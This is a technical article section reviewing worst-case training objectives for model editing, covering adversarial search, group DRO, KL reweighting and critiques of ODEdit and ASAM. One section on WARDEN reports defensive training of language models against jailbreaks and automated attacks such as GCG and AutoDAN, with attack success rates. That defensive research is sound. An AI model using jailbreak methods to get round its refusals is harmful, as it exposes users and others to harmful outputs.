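$$\max\big\{-\log p_{\theta_e}(\text{Marsh}\mid x'),\;-\log p_{\theta_e}(\text{Halloran}\mid x')\big\}\;\ge\;\log 2\approx 0.693.$$

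No editor can do better than this. If the training objective is the maximum of the two losses, the best editor gives each name a probability of one half at $x'$, which is useless for both purposes. If the objective is instead an average with a weight of 1% on each loss, the conflict adds at least 0.014 to the mean, which an evaluator would probably overlook.

This can happen even when the ball contains no other prompt. If the edit must hold within $\varepsilon$ of its own prompt, and the old answer must hold within $\varepsilon$ of an out-of-scope prompt, the two balls overlap once $\varepsilon$ exceeds half the distance between the prompts. The same bound then applies throughout the overlap. Hard out-of-scope examples, which look most like the edit prompt, therefore limit the radius, and someone choosing $\varepsilon$ could first measure the distance to them.

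A list can have the same fault if its writer gives the wrong answer for one prompt, but the mistake is easier to correct because the prompt is written out.

### The training loop

With a family chosen, the standard way to lower the worst-case risk is a loop:

1. Hold the edit fixed and search the family for the change with the highest loss (the inner maximisation).
2. Hold that change fixed.
3. Take one gradient step on the edit's parameters to lower the loss at that change, then search again.

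With a list, the search is just a comparison of losses. In an embedding ball, the usual method is projected gradient ascent, which Mądry and colleagues use for images. Writing $x_e$ for the embedded edit prompt, each search step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta_e;\,x_e+\delta_t,\,y_e)\Big).$$

Each coordinate moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\Delta$ moves any point outside the ball back to its edge. Ten search steps need ten extra forward and backward passes, so each update of the edit takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training on one prompt. That is a serious burden when training a whole model but may be practical for a single edit.

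The loop needs an editor that uses gradients in at least one step. ROME uses them to choose the vector $v_*$, so one could replace the average loss in that step with a maximum and leave the rest of ROME unchanged.

### Why holding the worst member fixed is allowed

The loop seems to leave something out. When the edit changes, the worst phrasing can change as well, yet the gradient in step 3 treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this. Let $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{d\in D}\ell_d(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss, where $D$ is closed and bounded, $\ell_d(\theta)$ is continuous in $d$ and $\theta$ together, and its gradient in $\theta$ is continuous too. If there is a single worst member $d^*$ at $\theta$, then

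$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla\ell_{d^*}(\theta).$$

After a small step $h$, the member $d^*$ is still in the family, so the worst-case loss changes by at least $\ell_{d^*}(\theta+h)-\ell_{d^*}(\theta)$. The worst member after the step, $d_h$, was also in the family before it, so the worst-case loss changes by at most $\ell_{d_h}(\theta+h)-\ell_{d_h}(\theta)$. As $h$ shrinks, $d_h$ approaches $d^*$, and both bounds equal $\nabla\ell_{d^*}(\theta)\cdot h$ to first order. The movement of the worst member therefore has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss.

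The theorem is less helpful when several members tie for worst. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version for losses that are convex in the parameters. At a tie, $\varphi$ has a kink, and its possible slopes are the gradients of the tied members and all their weighted averages. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the gradient at any single solution of the inner problem gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample where a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

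Updating on only one of the worst phrasings can raise the worst-case loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose the edit has two adjustable parameters, and two phrasings tie for the worst loss at 1.5. Their losses are linear in the parameters, with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. If the loop picks the first phrasing and steps against its gradient with step size 0.1, the loss on that phrasing falls to 1.0, but the loss on the other rises to 1.8. A smaller step would reduce this rise but not eliminate it. Stepping against the average gradient, $(1,0)$, with the same step size lowers both losses to 1.4.

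*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* proposes a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, which finds several worst-case inputs and combines their gradients using the weights that give the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to apply it to language models.

The loop tends to produce ties because it lowers the loss on the worst phrasing until another is just as bad, then works on that one, and often ends up switching between the two. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that even for a linear classifier, the process may never settle when the model and the adversary take turns giving their best response, although their game has a single equilibrium that is provably robust.

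### When the search finds only a local maximum

For a list, the search always finds the worst member. Gradient ascent in a ball may stop at a local maximum, $\hat d$, even though a more distant change in the ball has a higher loss. The loss at $\hat d$ is then only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and an edit may look safe because the search missed a worse change.

Training suffers as well. Lowering the loss at a local maximum improves the worst case near that point, but not necessarily over the whole ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a suboptimal solution to the inner problem can give a useless direction, or even a gradient of exactly zero, which stops training. In the Orvane edit, the gradient would be nearly zero if the search ended where the model already gives "Lena Marsh" a probability close to one. The edit would then hardly change,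 even if another point in the ball had a loss of 4.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is only approximately solved, but that such training seems to work in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. The best evidence that the search is usually good enough comes from Mądry and colleagues. They ran the ascent on images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), using 100,000 random starting points in the ball around an image. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. As they acknowledge, this doesn't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

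It is unclear how much of this carries over to text. Searching an embedding ball is at least the same kind of problem, but searching over real prompts means choosing among discrete words, where gradients are only a rough guide. Searches also have a long record of failing unnoticed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note that many published defences gave a false sense of robustness, and they try to diagnose attacks whose optimisation went wrong.

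Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand a strong adversary than to classify clean images. This could matter for editors, because a rank-one change to a single matrix has few free parameters. If a worst-case edit fails to converge, the editor may have too little capacity for the family.

### Group DRO, one step at a time

Switching completely to the current worst member makes training jump about. Group DRO avoids this by giving each group a weight and moving the weights gradually. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the mean loss of group $g$, for $g=1,\dots,m$. The largest group mean equals the largest weighted average of the group means, so the problem becomes

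$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

To update the weights, we want new ones, $q'$, that put more weight on high losses without moving far from the old ones. Measuring that distance with the KL divergence gives

$$q'=\arg\max_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\sum_g r_g L_g-\sum_g r_g\log\frac{r_g}{q_g}\Big\},$$

where $r$ ranges over all possible sets of weights and the step size $\eta$ controls how fast they move. Adding a multiplier $\mu$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and setting the derivative with respect to $r_g$ to zero, gives $\eta L_g-\log(r_g/q_g)-1-\mu=0$. Solving for $r_g$ and rescaling,

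$$q'_g=\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{j}q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

This is the exponentiated gradient step that Sagawa and colleagues use. An ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, $\sum_g q'_g L_g(\theta)$, then updates the parameters.

Suppose the Orvane edit has three groups, with losses of 0.1 on short questions, 0.2 on long conversations and 2.0 on expressions of doubt. The weights start equal and the step size is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.105, 1.221 and 7.389, which add up to 9.716, so the new weights are about 0.11, 0.13 and 0.76. The weighted loss is now 1.56, compared with a plain mean of 0.77, and most of the next gradient step goes towards fixing the replies to doubtful users. If the losses stayed the same for another step, the weight on that group would reach 0.95. If training instead made the three losses equal, the weights would stop changing.

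An earlier group DRO algorithm picked only the worst group at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues saw it become unstable in some settings. Their version took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. They prove that, for convex losses, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Editing a neural network is not a convex problem, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Guessing which prompts are hard and giving them a larger fixed weight, for example by adding extra copies to the training set, is simpler than DRO but can lead to a higher worst-case loss. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights does produce the same solution as DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold in general, using a two-example counterexample in which the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0. Fixed weights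 also did worse in practice on MultiNLI, their sentence-comparison dataset. Sampling all groups equally often gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for plain averaging and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Exponential weights from a KL penalty

The same algebra works without groups. Let the adversary choose any distribution $Q$ over changes, but charge it $\tau$ times the divergence from $P$:

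$$\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}[\ell_d]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[e^{\ell_d/\tau}\big],\qquad Q^*(d)\propto P(d)\,e^{\ell_d/\tau}.$$

With equal starting weights and $\tau=1$, losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 again get weights of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.76. One group DRO step from $P$ therefore gives the same weights as a KL penalty with $\tau=1/\eta$. But group DRO starts each later step from the latest weights, so a group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight, while the penalty always starts from $P$.

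Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves the objective from the average loss toward the maximum. For the three losses above, whose mean is 0.77 and maximum is 2.0, the objective is 0.81 at $\tau=10$, 1.18 at $\tau=1$, and 1.89 at $\tau=0.1$. For any positive $\tau$, the maximizing $Q$ is unique and has a closed form, so Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient.

If the objective has a hard limit on the divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$, the limit determines the temperature. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use the exact formula

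$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}[\ell_d]=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[e^{\ell_d/\tau}\big]\Big\},$$

which turns a search over distributions into a search for one number. They also use a chi-squared ball, which bounds the average squared relative change in the weights. The worst case over that ball is at most the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation. At $\rho=0.1$, the radius they used, the bound for the three losses is 1.04.

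Reweighting takes far less computation than searching a ball. Jin and colleagues applied it to segments of a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, which raised training time from 10 hours to about 11 hours 40 minutes. The KL version improved accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 37.84% to 40.54% but reduced it on HumanEval from 87.80% to 85.37%. Plain supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.54% on LiveCodeBench.

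Xu and colleagues used exponential weights when training models on people's preferences between answers. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with $\tau=0.01$, the instruction-following score rose from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, while a multi-step reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The mathematics baseline of 0.03 is low enough that ordinary training may have damaged the model, in which case part of the gain comes from avoiding that damage.

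Exponential weights also magnify mistakes in the family. Suppose one prompt in the family is out of scope, and the conflict with locality holds its loss at 0.693 while every other prompt has a loss of 0.05. At $\tau=0.1$, that prompt gets about 620 times the weight of any other, so nearly all the weight goes to a loss that training cannot reduce. Reading the prompts with the largest weights before lowering the temperature can catch such mistakes.

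### When every training loss is close to zero

All these methods depend on some training losses being higher than others. Sagawa and colleagues found that this often stops being true in large neural networks. With only a few groups, if the average loss is near zero, every group's loss is too, so the model is nearly optimal for both the average-case and worst-case objectives. Many other parameter settings fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs, and neither objective can be used to choose among them.

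They tested this on three datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. In CelebA the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are rare. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group of the test set, first for training on average loss and then for group DRO.

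| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the model fits the data | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the size of the weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not listed |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the first row, both kinds of training reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group of the training set. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it brought a gain of about 17 points on Waterbirds. When a strong penalty or early stopping kept the models from fitting all the training data, average training sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO protected it. Group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower in four of the five comparisons, but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds with the strong penalty. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the stronger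 penalty didn't.

Model editing often resembles the case in the first row, because a few phrasings of one fact are easy to fit. Suppose an editor brings six phrasings of the Orvane edit to losses between 0.001 and 0.01. With $\tau=1$, the exponential weights then differ by less than 1%, so a DRO objective is practically the same as the average. The model's behavior on a seventh phrasing depends on other choices, such as the layer, the limit on the size of the weight change, the locality penalty and when training stops. If switching to a worst-case loss brings no improvement in this setting, that isn't evidence that worst-case training doesn't help edits.

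One solution is to use a harder family of inputs, with a search that keeps producing new phrasings or points in a ball as the edit improves. The other is to stop the editor from fitting every input, by limiting the weight change or by making many edits share one matrix. Limiting the weight change without a worst-case objective could make worst-case performance worse. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut average training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. By analogy, an editor that minimises an average while keeping its weight change small to protect locality may fail on rare phrasings. This is an inference from classifiers, and it would be easy to test on edits.

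Even with regularisation, small groups did worse on new data than on training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. For an editor trained on four dialogues and a hundred short questions, the added terms would be $C/2$ and $C/10$, so training would give the dialogues more weight.

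### WARDEN

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which trains models to refuse harmful requests. It shows the effect of DRO weights in a language model when the base method leaves many failures. WARDEN is not an editing method, unlike the multimodal editors ODEdit and ASAM, which also have worst-case objectives. It changes the model's response to a whole class of requests rather than inserting a single fact.

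WARDEN builds on three existing methods, called CAT, CAPO and MixAT. CAT and CAPO search a ball around the embeddings of a harmful request for the change most likely to produce a harmful answer, then train the model to refuse there. MixAT adds some attacks made of real text. All three average the resulting losses over examples. WARDEN keeps the attacks and the optimiser and replaces the average over a batch of $B$ losses $L_i$ with

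$$\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

This is the KL formula above with radius $\varepsilon$ and temperature $\lambda+\kappa$, where the small constant $\kappa$ keeps the temperature above zero. One version learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and the other solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step.

The evaluation used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal), and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the four kinds. The harmless score measures performance on 40 simple, innocent queries, so a model that refuses too much scores poorly. The table compares each retrained base method with the version of WARDEN that solves for $\lambda$,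 with results given as percentages.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless score, base | Harmless score, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
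| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest reductions came where the most attacks still succeeded after averaging. On Llama-2 with CAPO, no attack had succeeded, so no reduction was possible. This pattern is consistent with the near-zero-loss limit, though these are test results, not training losses. The test attacks were real text, while CAT and CAPO trained on points in an embedding ball. On Zephyr, CAT alone cut attack success from 85.6% to 7.5%, so robustness in the ball can carry over to actual prompts, at least for refusals.

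WARDEN sometimes lowered the harmless score sharply. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe Llama-3 as the main exception to WARDEN's good results. On CAT, the version that learns $\lambda$ reduced Llama-3's attack success from 6.3% to zero but also lowered its harmless score from 100% to 65%. Their figures for Zephyr with CAPO are worse, with a harmless score of 47.5% after WARDEN. In model editing terms, this is a failure of locality, since training on hard cases changed answers that should have stayed the same.

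The smaller differences in the table come from very few requests. With 40 requests, each one changes an automated attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. On Llama-3, for example, WARDEN reduced GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 17.5%, a difference of two requests.

The strength of the reweighting also needed tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, probably because training concentrated on a few extreme examples. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave an attack success of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% from plain averaging, while solving for $\lambda$ at each step gave 20.6%. The best radius ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 across models and base methods, so it will probably need tuning again when this objective is used for model editing. Reweighting also doesn't create new attacks, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues caution that emphasising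 the hard examples in the training data doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that look substantially different.

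## What worst-case objectives have achieved in model editing

Two methods from 2026 for editing single facts, ODEdit (Su and colleagues) and ASAM (*Beyond Binary Edits*), start from a worst-case objective over inputs. Both are add-ons to existing editors for models that take images as well as text, and both raised average success on rephrased inputs for most of the editors they were tested with. But neither method minimises a maximum during training, and neither paper reports how edits in general do on their worst input, so it is hard to credit the gains to worst-case training.

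### ODEdit's three risks

The worst case for ODEdit is the environment (a distribution of inputs and answers) with the largest mean risk. The risk is the sum of three terms, one for each standard metric.

The reliability risk is the usual negative log probability of the new answer on the edit prompt. The locality risk is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' answer distributions on out-of-scope inputs.

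The generality risk is more unusual, because it doesn't check whether the model gives the new answer to a rephrased prompt. It compares hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes its answer. With $z_e$ the last hidden state for an edit prompt and $z_r$ the one for a rephrased prompt, the risk is the maximum mean discrepancy

$$R_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_e,z_e')\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_r,z_r')\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_e,z_r)\big],$$

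where $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby vectors and close to zero for distant ones. The result is zero when the two sets of vectors have the same distribution.

All three expectations are averages, so in a large set, one rephrasing that lands far from the rest hardly changes the total. The formula also matches distributions rather than pairing each rephrasing with its own edit's prompt. If the rephrasings of the Orvane edit and some other edit were swapped, each landing on the hidden states of the other's prompt, the generality risk would still be zero.

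### From a maximum to an average with a penalty

Searching every possible environment for the worst one is intractable, so Su and colleagues replace the search. They assume that an environment affects the risk only through a classifier $\omega$, which turns the model's features into predictions, and that every $\omega$ they consider corresponds to some environment. The maximum over environments is then a maximum over $\omega$. Writing $R(\omega,\theta_e)$ for the sum of the three risks, they train the edit on

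$$\min_{\theta_e}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[R(\omega,\theta_e)\big]+\lambda\,V(\theta_e)^2\Big\},\qquad V(\theta_e)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\,|\nabla_\omega R(\omega,\theta_e)|\,\big].$$

The first part is the average risk. The second penalizes variation, since $V$ measures how steeply, on average, the risk changes with $\omega$. Both can be estimated from a random sample of $\omega$, without searching for a value that makes the risk high.

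Proposition 4.2 connects this objective to the maximum. For any edit with $V>0$, it states that some non-negative $\lambda$ makes the penalised average equal to the worst-case risk. The proof in the appendix simply defines the coefficient as

$$\lambda(\theta_e)=\frac{\max_\omega R(\omega,\theta_e)-\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[R(\omega,\theta_e)\big]}{V(\theta_e)^2}.$$

Multiplying $\lambda$ by $V^2$ gives the gap between the maximum and the mean, and adding the mean gives the maximum. This would be equally correct with any other positive quantity in place of $V^2$, such as the number of words in the prompt, so the proposition gives no reason to penalise variation in particular. It also doesn't help anyone compute the maximum, because $\lambda$ is unknown until the maximum is known.

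Su and colleagues also show that no fixed coefficient is enough. In their example, the edit has one parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, $\omega$ is uniform between $-0.9$ and $0.1$, and the risk is $1+\omega\theta$. The worst-case risk is lowest at $\theta=0$, where it equals 1. With a fixed $\lambda$ the training objective is

$$1-0.4\,\theta+\lambda\theta^2,$$

which never has its minimum at zero. At $\lambda=10$, however, the minimum is at $\theta=0.02$, where the worst-case risk is 1.002, so a large fixed coefficient gets close enough for any practical purpose. The exact coefficient in this example works out at $1/(2|\theta|)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches the solution.

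During training, a small neural network supplies $\lambda$. Its parameters $\psi$ follow the gradient that increases the penalty,

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\gamma\,\nabla_\psi\lambda\cdot V(\theta_e)^2,$$

with step size $\gamma$. The maximum does not appear in this update. Because $V^2$ is never negative, a small step either raises $\lambda$ or leaves it alone, whether the current coefficient is below the value in the proof or already far above it. The network's output layer keeps $\lambda$ positive but puts no upper limit on it. So the coefficient depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, and nothing ties it to the true gap between the maximum and the mean.

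Too large a coefficient can lead training to select the wrong edit. Suppose one version of the Orvane edit has a risk of 0.5 in every environment, while another has a risk that rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 as $\omega$ goes from 0 to 1. The second version is better in every environment. Its mean is 0.15 and its $V^2$ is 0.01, so the coefficient in the proof would be 5, giving a penalised average of exactly 0.2. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 35, however, the first version has the lower training objective, because its risk never varies and so incurs no penalty.

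Su and colleagues found that the coefficient has to stay moderate. A fixed value of 0.0001 was too weak, a fixed value of 0.01 lowered three of the four scores, and the learned coefficient did better than either. This is decent evidence for letting the coefficient adapt during training, but not for any link to the maximum.

A penalty on variation can still help with the worst case. If $\omega$ is a single number, uniform over an interval of length $L$, the largest risk is at most the mean plus $L\,V$, so lowering both terms limits the worst case. This bound no longer holds in many dimensions, because a tall and very narrow spike in the risk, such as a rare phrasing on which the edit fails completely, adds almost nothing to the average slope.

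### Gains and losses with ODEdit

Su and colleagues tested ODEdit on MMEdit, the benchmark from *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*. MMEdit has two tasks, editing answers to questions about images (E-VQA) and editing image captions (E-IC). They used two models, BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4, and added ODEdit to four editors. The table gives E-VQA scores as percentages, first for the original editor and then with ODEdit.

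| Model | Editor | Generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | WISE | 83.33 / 83.33 | 16.89 / 13.83 |
| BLIP2-OPT | MEND | 97.20 / 97.20 | 94.23 / 91.75 |
| BLIP2-OPT | T-Patcher | 77.82 / 80.47 | 85.28 / 85.37 |
| BLIP2-OPT | UniKE | 87.18 / 89.34 | 93.15 / 93.27 |
| MiniGPT-4 | WISE | 100 / 97.50 | 52.15 / 62.14 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MEND | 96.00 / 97.00 | 88.25 / 88.61 |
| MiniGPT-4 | T-Patcher | 68.79 / 72.11 | 81.77 / 82.93 |
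| MiniGPT-4 | UniKE | 81.29 / 83.23 | 85.81 / 86.56 |

ODEdit raised generality in eleven of sixteen comparisons across both tasks, by at most 3.3 points, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. UniKE improved with ODEdit on every metric in every setting, and its gain was larger after several edits in a row. After ten edits to BLIP2-OPT, UniKE's generality on E-VQA was 81.25% with ODEdit and 76.58% without. The claim that ODEdit "consistently improves four evaluation metrics" is too strong for the other editors.

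On MiniGPT-4, WISE alone scored 100% on the rephrased inputs in the test, but with ODEdit added, 2.5% of them failed. ODEdit also raised image locality by ten points, which might justify those failures for someone who cares about the model's behavior on unrelated images. But by the worst-case criterion that ODEdit starts from, the edits got worse.

An ablation shows where UniKE's gain in generality comes from. Plain UniKE scored 87.18% on E-VQA and 73.84% on E-IC, and adding the full ODEdit method raised these scores to 89.34% and 75.49%. Without the generality risk, ODEdit still had the variation penalty and the other two risks, but the scores fell to 86.59% and 71.24%, slightly below plain UniKE. The whole improvement therefore depends on the generality risk, an average-case objective that aligns rephrased prompts with the originals. The penalty may do more when the generality risk is also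 present. Testing this would require comparing the full method with the same three risks and no penalty, and the closest run Su and colleagues report fixes the penalty's coefficient at 0.0001.

(The ablation and the main results also disagree about text locality. With ODEdit, UniKE scores 96.17% on E-VQA in the main results and 95.46% in the ablation. Plain UniKE's 95.98% lies between the two, so it is unclear whether ODEdit helped or hurt. The same thing happens on E-IC.)

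Using several rephrased prompts in the generality risk worked no better than using one. With MEND on BLIP2-OPT captions, generality was 64.40% with one prompt and 63.59% with several, while reliability fell from 79.40% to 76.81%. Su and colleagues suggest that extra prompts add noise and encourage spurious correlations. Another possible reason is that averaging over more prompts gives each hard one less weight, and a worst-case loss might have used the extra prompts better. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

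Training with ODEdit also took more computation. MEND trained for 25,000 steps on BLIP2-OPT captions without ODEdit and for 45,000 steps with it, and each step took longer. Multiplying steps by time per step gives about 2.1 times the training time, and generality rose by 1.6 points. On MiniGPT-4, the same calculation gives about 1.7 times the training time, and generality fell by 0.4 points. Memory use on BLIP2-OPT rose from 14.75 to 36.05 gigabytes. WISE's training time rose by only about 14% on BLIP2-OPT.

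### ASAM's search

*Beyond Binary Edits* has the strictest definition of a successful edit in this literature. It groups equivalent image-text pairs into a knowledge unit with a single correct answer, and calls an edit robust only if the model gives that answer for every pair in the unit. Huang and colleagues stated the same worst-case property for text but scored it with a mean. ASAM's generality score is also an average, the expected success over members of the unit.

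To find hard members, ASAM joins the embeddings of the image and the text into one vector $z$ and looks for a small change that makes the new answer $y^*$ less likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;-\log p_\theta\big(y^*\mid z+\delta\big).$$

It approximates the maximum with a single step of gradient ascent from a random starting point. Repeating this gives several variants of the prompt, four in the reported experiments.

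It is unclear whether the search uses the parameters of the pre-trained model or those of the partly edited model. The paper writes the search with $\theta$, its symbol for the pre-trained parameters, and uses $\theta'$ for the edited ones. But the text describes directions that challenge the "current model parameters", which would normally mean the parameters partway through the edit. The released code could show which parameters the search uses.

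It matters whether the search for worst cases runs on the unedited or the edited model. Before the Orvane edit, the model might give "Lena Marsh" a probability of 0.001 on the edit prompt, a loss of 6.9. A search on that model finds nearby points where the loss is even higher, which are the points where the model is most confident in her predecessor. After the edit, the model may handle those points correctly and fail at others. A search on the unedited model could also run just once, before editing begins, and the variants it found would then be fixed extra training data. The usual min-max loop avoids this by searching again after each update.

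ASAM's search somewhat resembles latent adversarial paraphrasing, which Fu and Barez (2025) developed for ordinary fine-tuning in *Same Question, Different Words* and which *Beyond Binary Edits* cites for its gradient step. Fu and Barez attack the model during training, alternating between search and update in the usual way. Their search looks for the largest perturbation of the hidden states that changes the loss by no more than a set amount, rather than the perturbation that maximises the loss. They hope that keeping the loss nearly constant preserves the meaning. They chose size as the target because, for Llama-2-13B, the paraphrases with the worst responses tended to lie further from the original query. The rank correlation between that distance and the drop in quality was only 0.36, so size is a rough guide.

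### ASAM's loss

Having found its variants, ASAM doesn't train the model to give the new answer on them. It passes the original prompt and the $n$ variants through the model up to the edited layer, scales each hidden state to unit length, and puts the vectors into a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_{n+1}$, measure how much the vectors spread along different directions. If all the vectors are identical, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The alignment loss is

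$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}e^{\sigma_j/\tau}},$$

and the total loss adds this, with a weight of 10, to ordinary reliability and locality losses.

The search therefore raises the loss for the new answer, while training lowers a different function, the disagreement between hidden states. Danskin's theorem, which justifies holding the worst member fixed during an update, assumes that both steps use the same function, so it does not apply to this procedure. Training on a different function makes ASAM less likely to force "Lena Marsh" onto a point that has drifted out of scope, but it also pulls that point's hidden state towards the original's, which could easily have the same effect.

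The alignment loss also pools the variants, whereas a worst-case loss would pick out the one furthest from the original. With the paper's settings of four variants and $\tau=4$, the loss is 1.19 when all five vectors are identical and 1.61 when all five are perpendicular. It is 1.28 both when one variant is perpendicular to the other four vectors, which are identical, and when every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.86. A maximum over variants would be far larger in the case with the perpendicular variant.

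(The singular values stay the same if one of the vectors is replaced by its exact opposite. The paper's proposition that a similarity matrix of rank one is equivalent to identical hidden states is therefore false as it stands, although with such small perturbations this probably never matters.)

The size of the search region should depend on how large a perturbation can get before the meaning changes. *Beyond Binary Edits* describes adjusting the size of the perturbation until a separate model judges that the unedited model's output has a different meaning, but the reported experiments list a single budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$.

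### Gains and losses with ASAM

ASAM raised generality in all twelve single-edit comparisons, a better record than ODEdit's, but only one gain exceeded 4 points. That gain was with WISE on BLIP2, where generality on E-VQA rose from 84.80% to 93.97%. On captions, it rose from 82.54% to 86.22%. With WISE on MiniGPT-4, the gains were 0.14 and 0.35 points, and with MEND they ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points across BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA and Qwen2VL, generality rose by between 0.01 and 1.17 points.

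An ablation on BLIP2 varies the source of the variants and the loss that aligns them. The table shows generality in percent.

| Training | E-VQA | E-IC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain WISE | 84.80 | 82.54 |
| ASAM's loss, original samples only | 92.00 | 84.14 |
| ASAM's loss, retrieved paraphrases | 92.00 | 84.93 |
| ASAM's loss, adversarial variants | 93.97 | 86.22 |
| Cosine loss, adversarial variants | 87.00 | 83.05 |
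| $\ell_2$-norm loss, adversarial variants | 87.67 | 83.00 |

On E-VQA, training without any variants already gives 7.2 of the 9.2 points, and it is not obvious why. If the variants were exact copies of the original, their hidden states would be identical and the alignment loss would have nothing to correct. The 7.2 points may instead come from some other difference from plain WISE, perhaps in the training settings, in which case they are not a benefit of robustness training.

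The adversarial search adds the remaining 2 points. On captions, it also adds about 2 of the total 3.7 points. The choice of alignment loss makes a bigger difference. With a cosine loss, the same adversarial variants gave 87.00% on E-VQA, 5 points lower than with ASAM's own loss and no variants.

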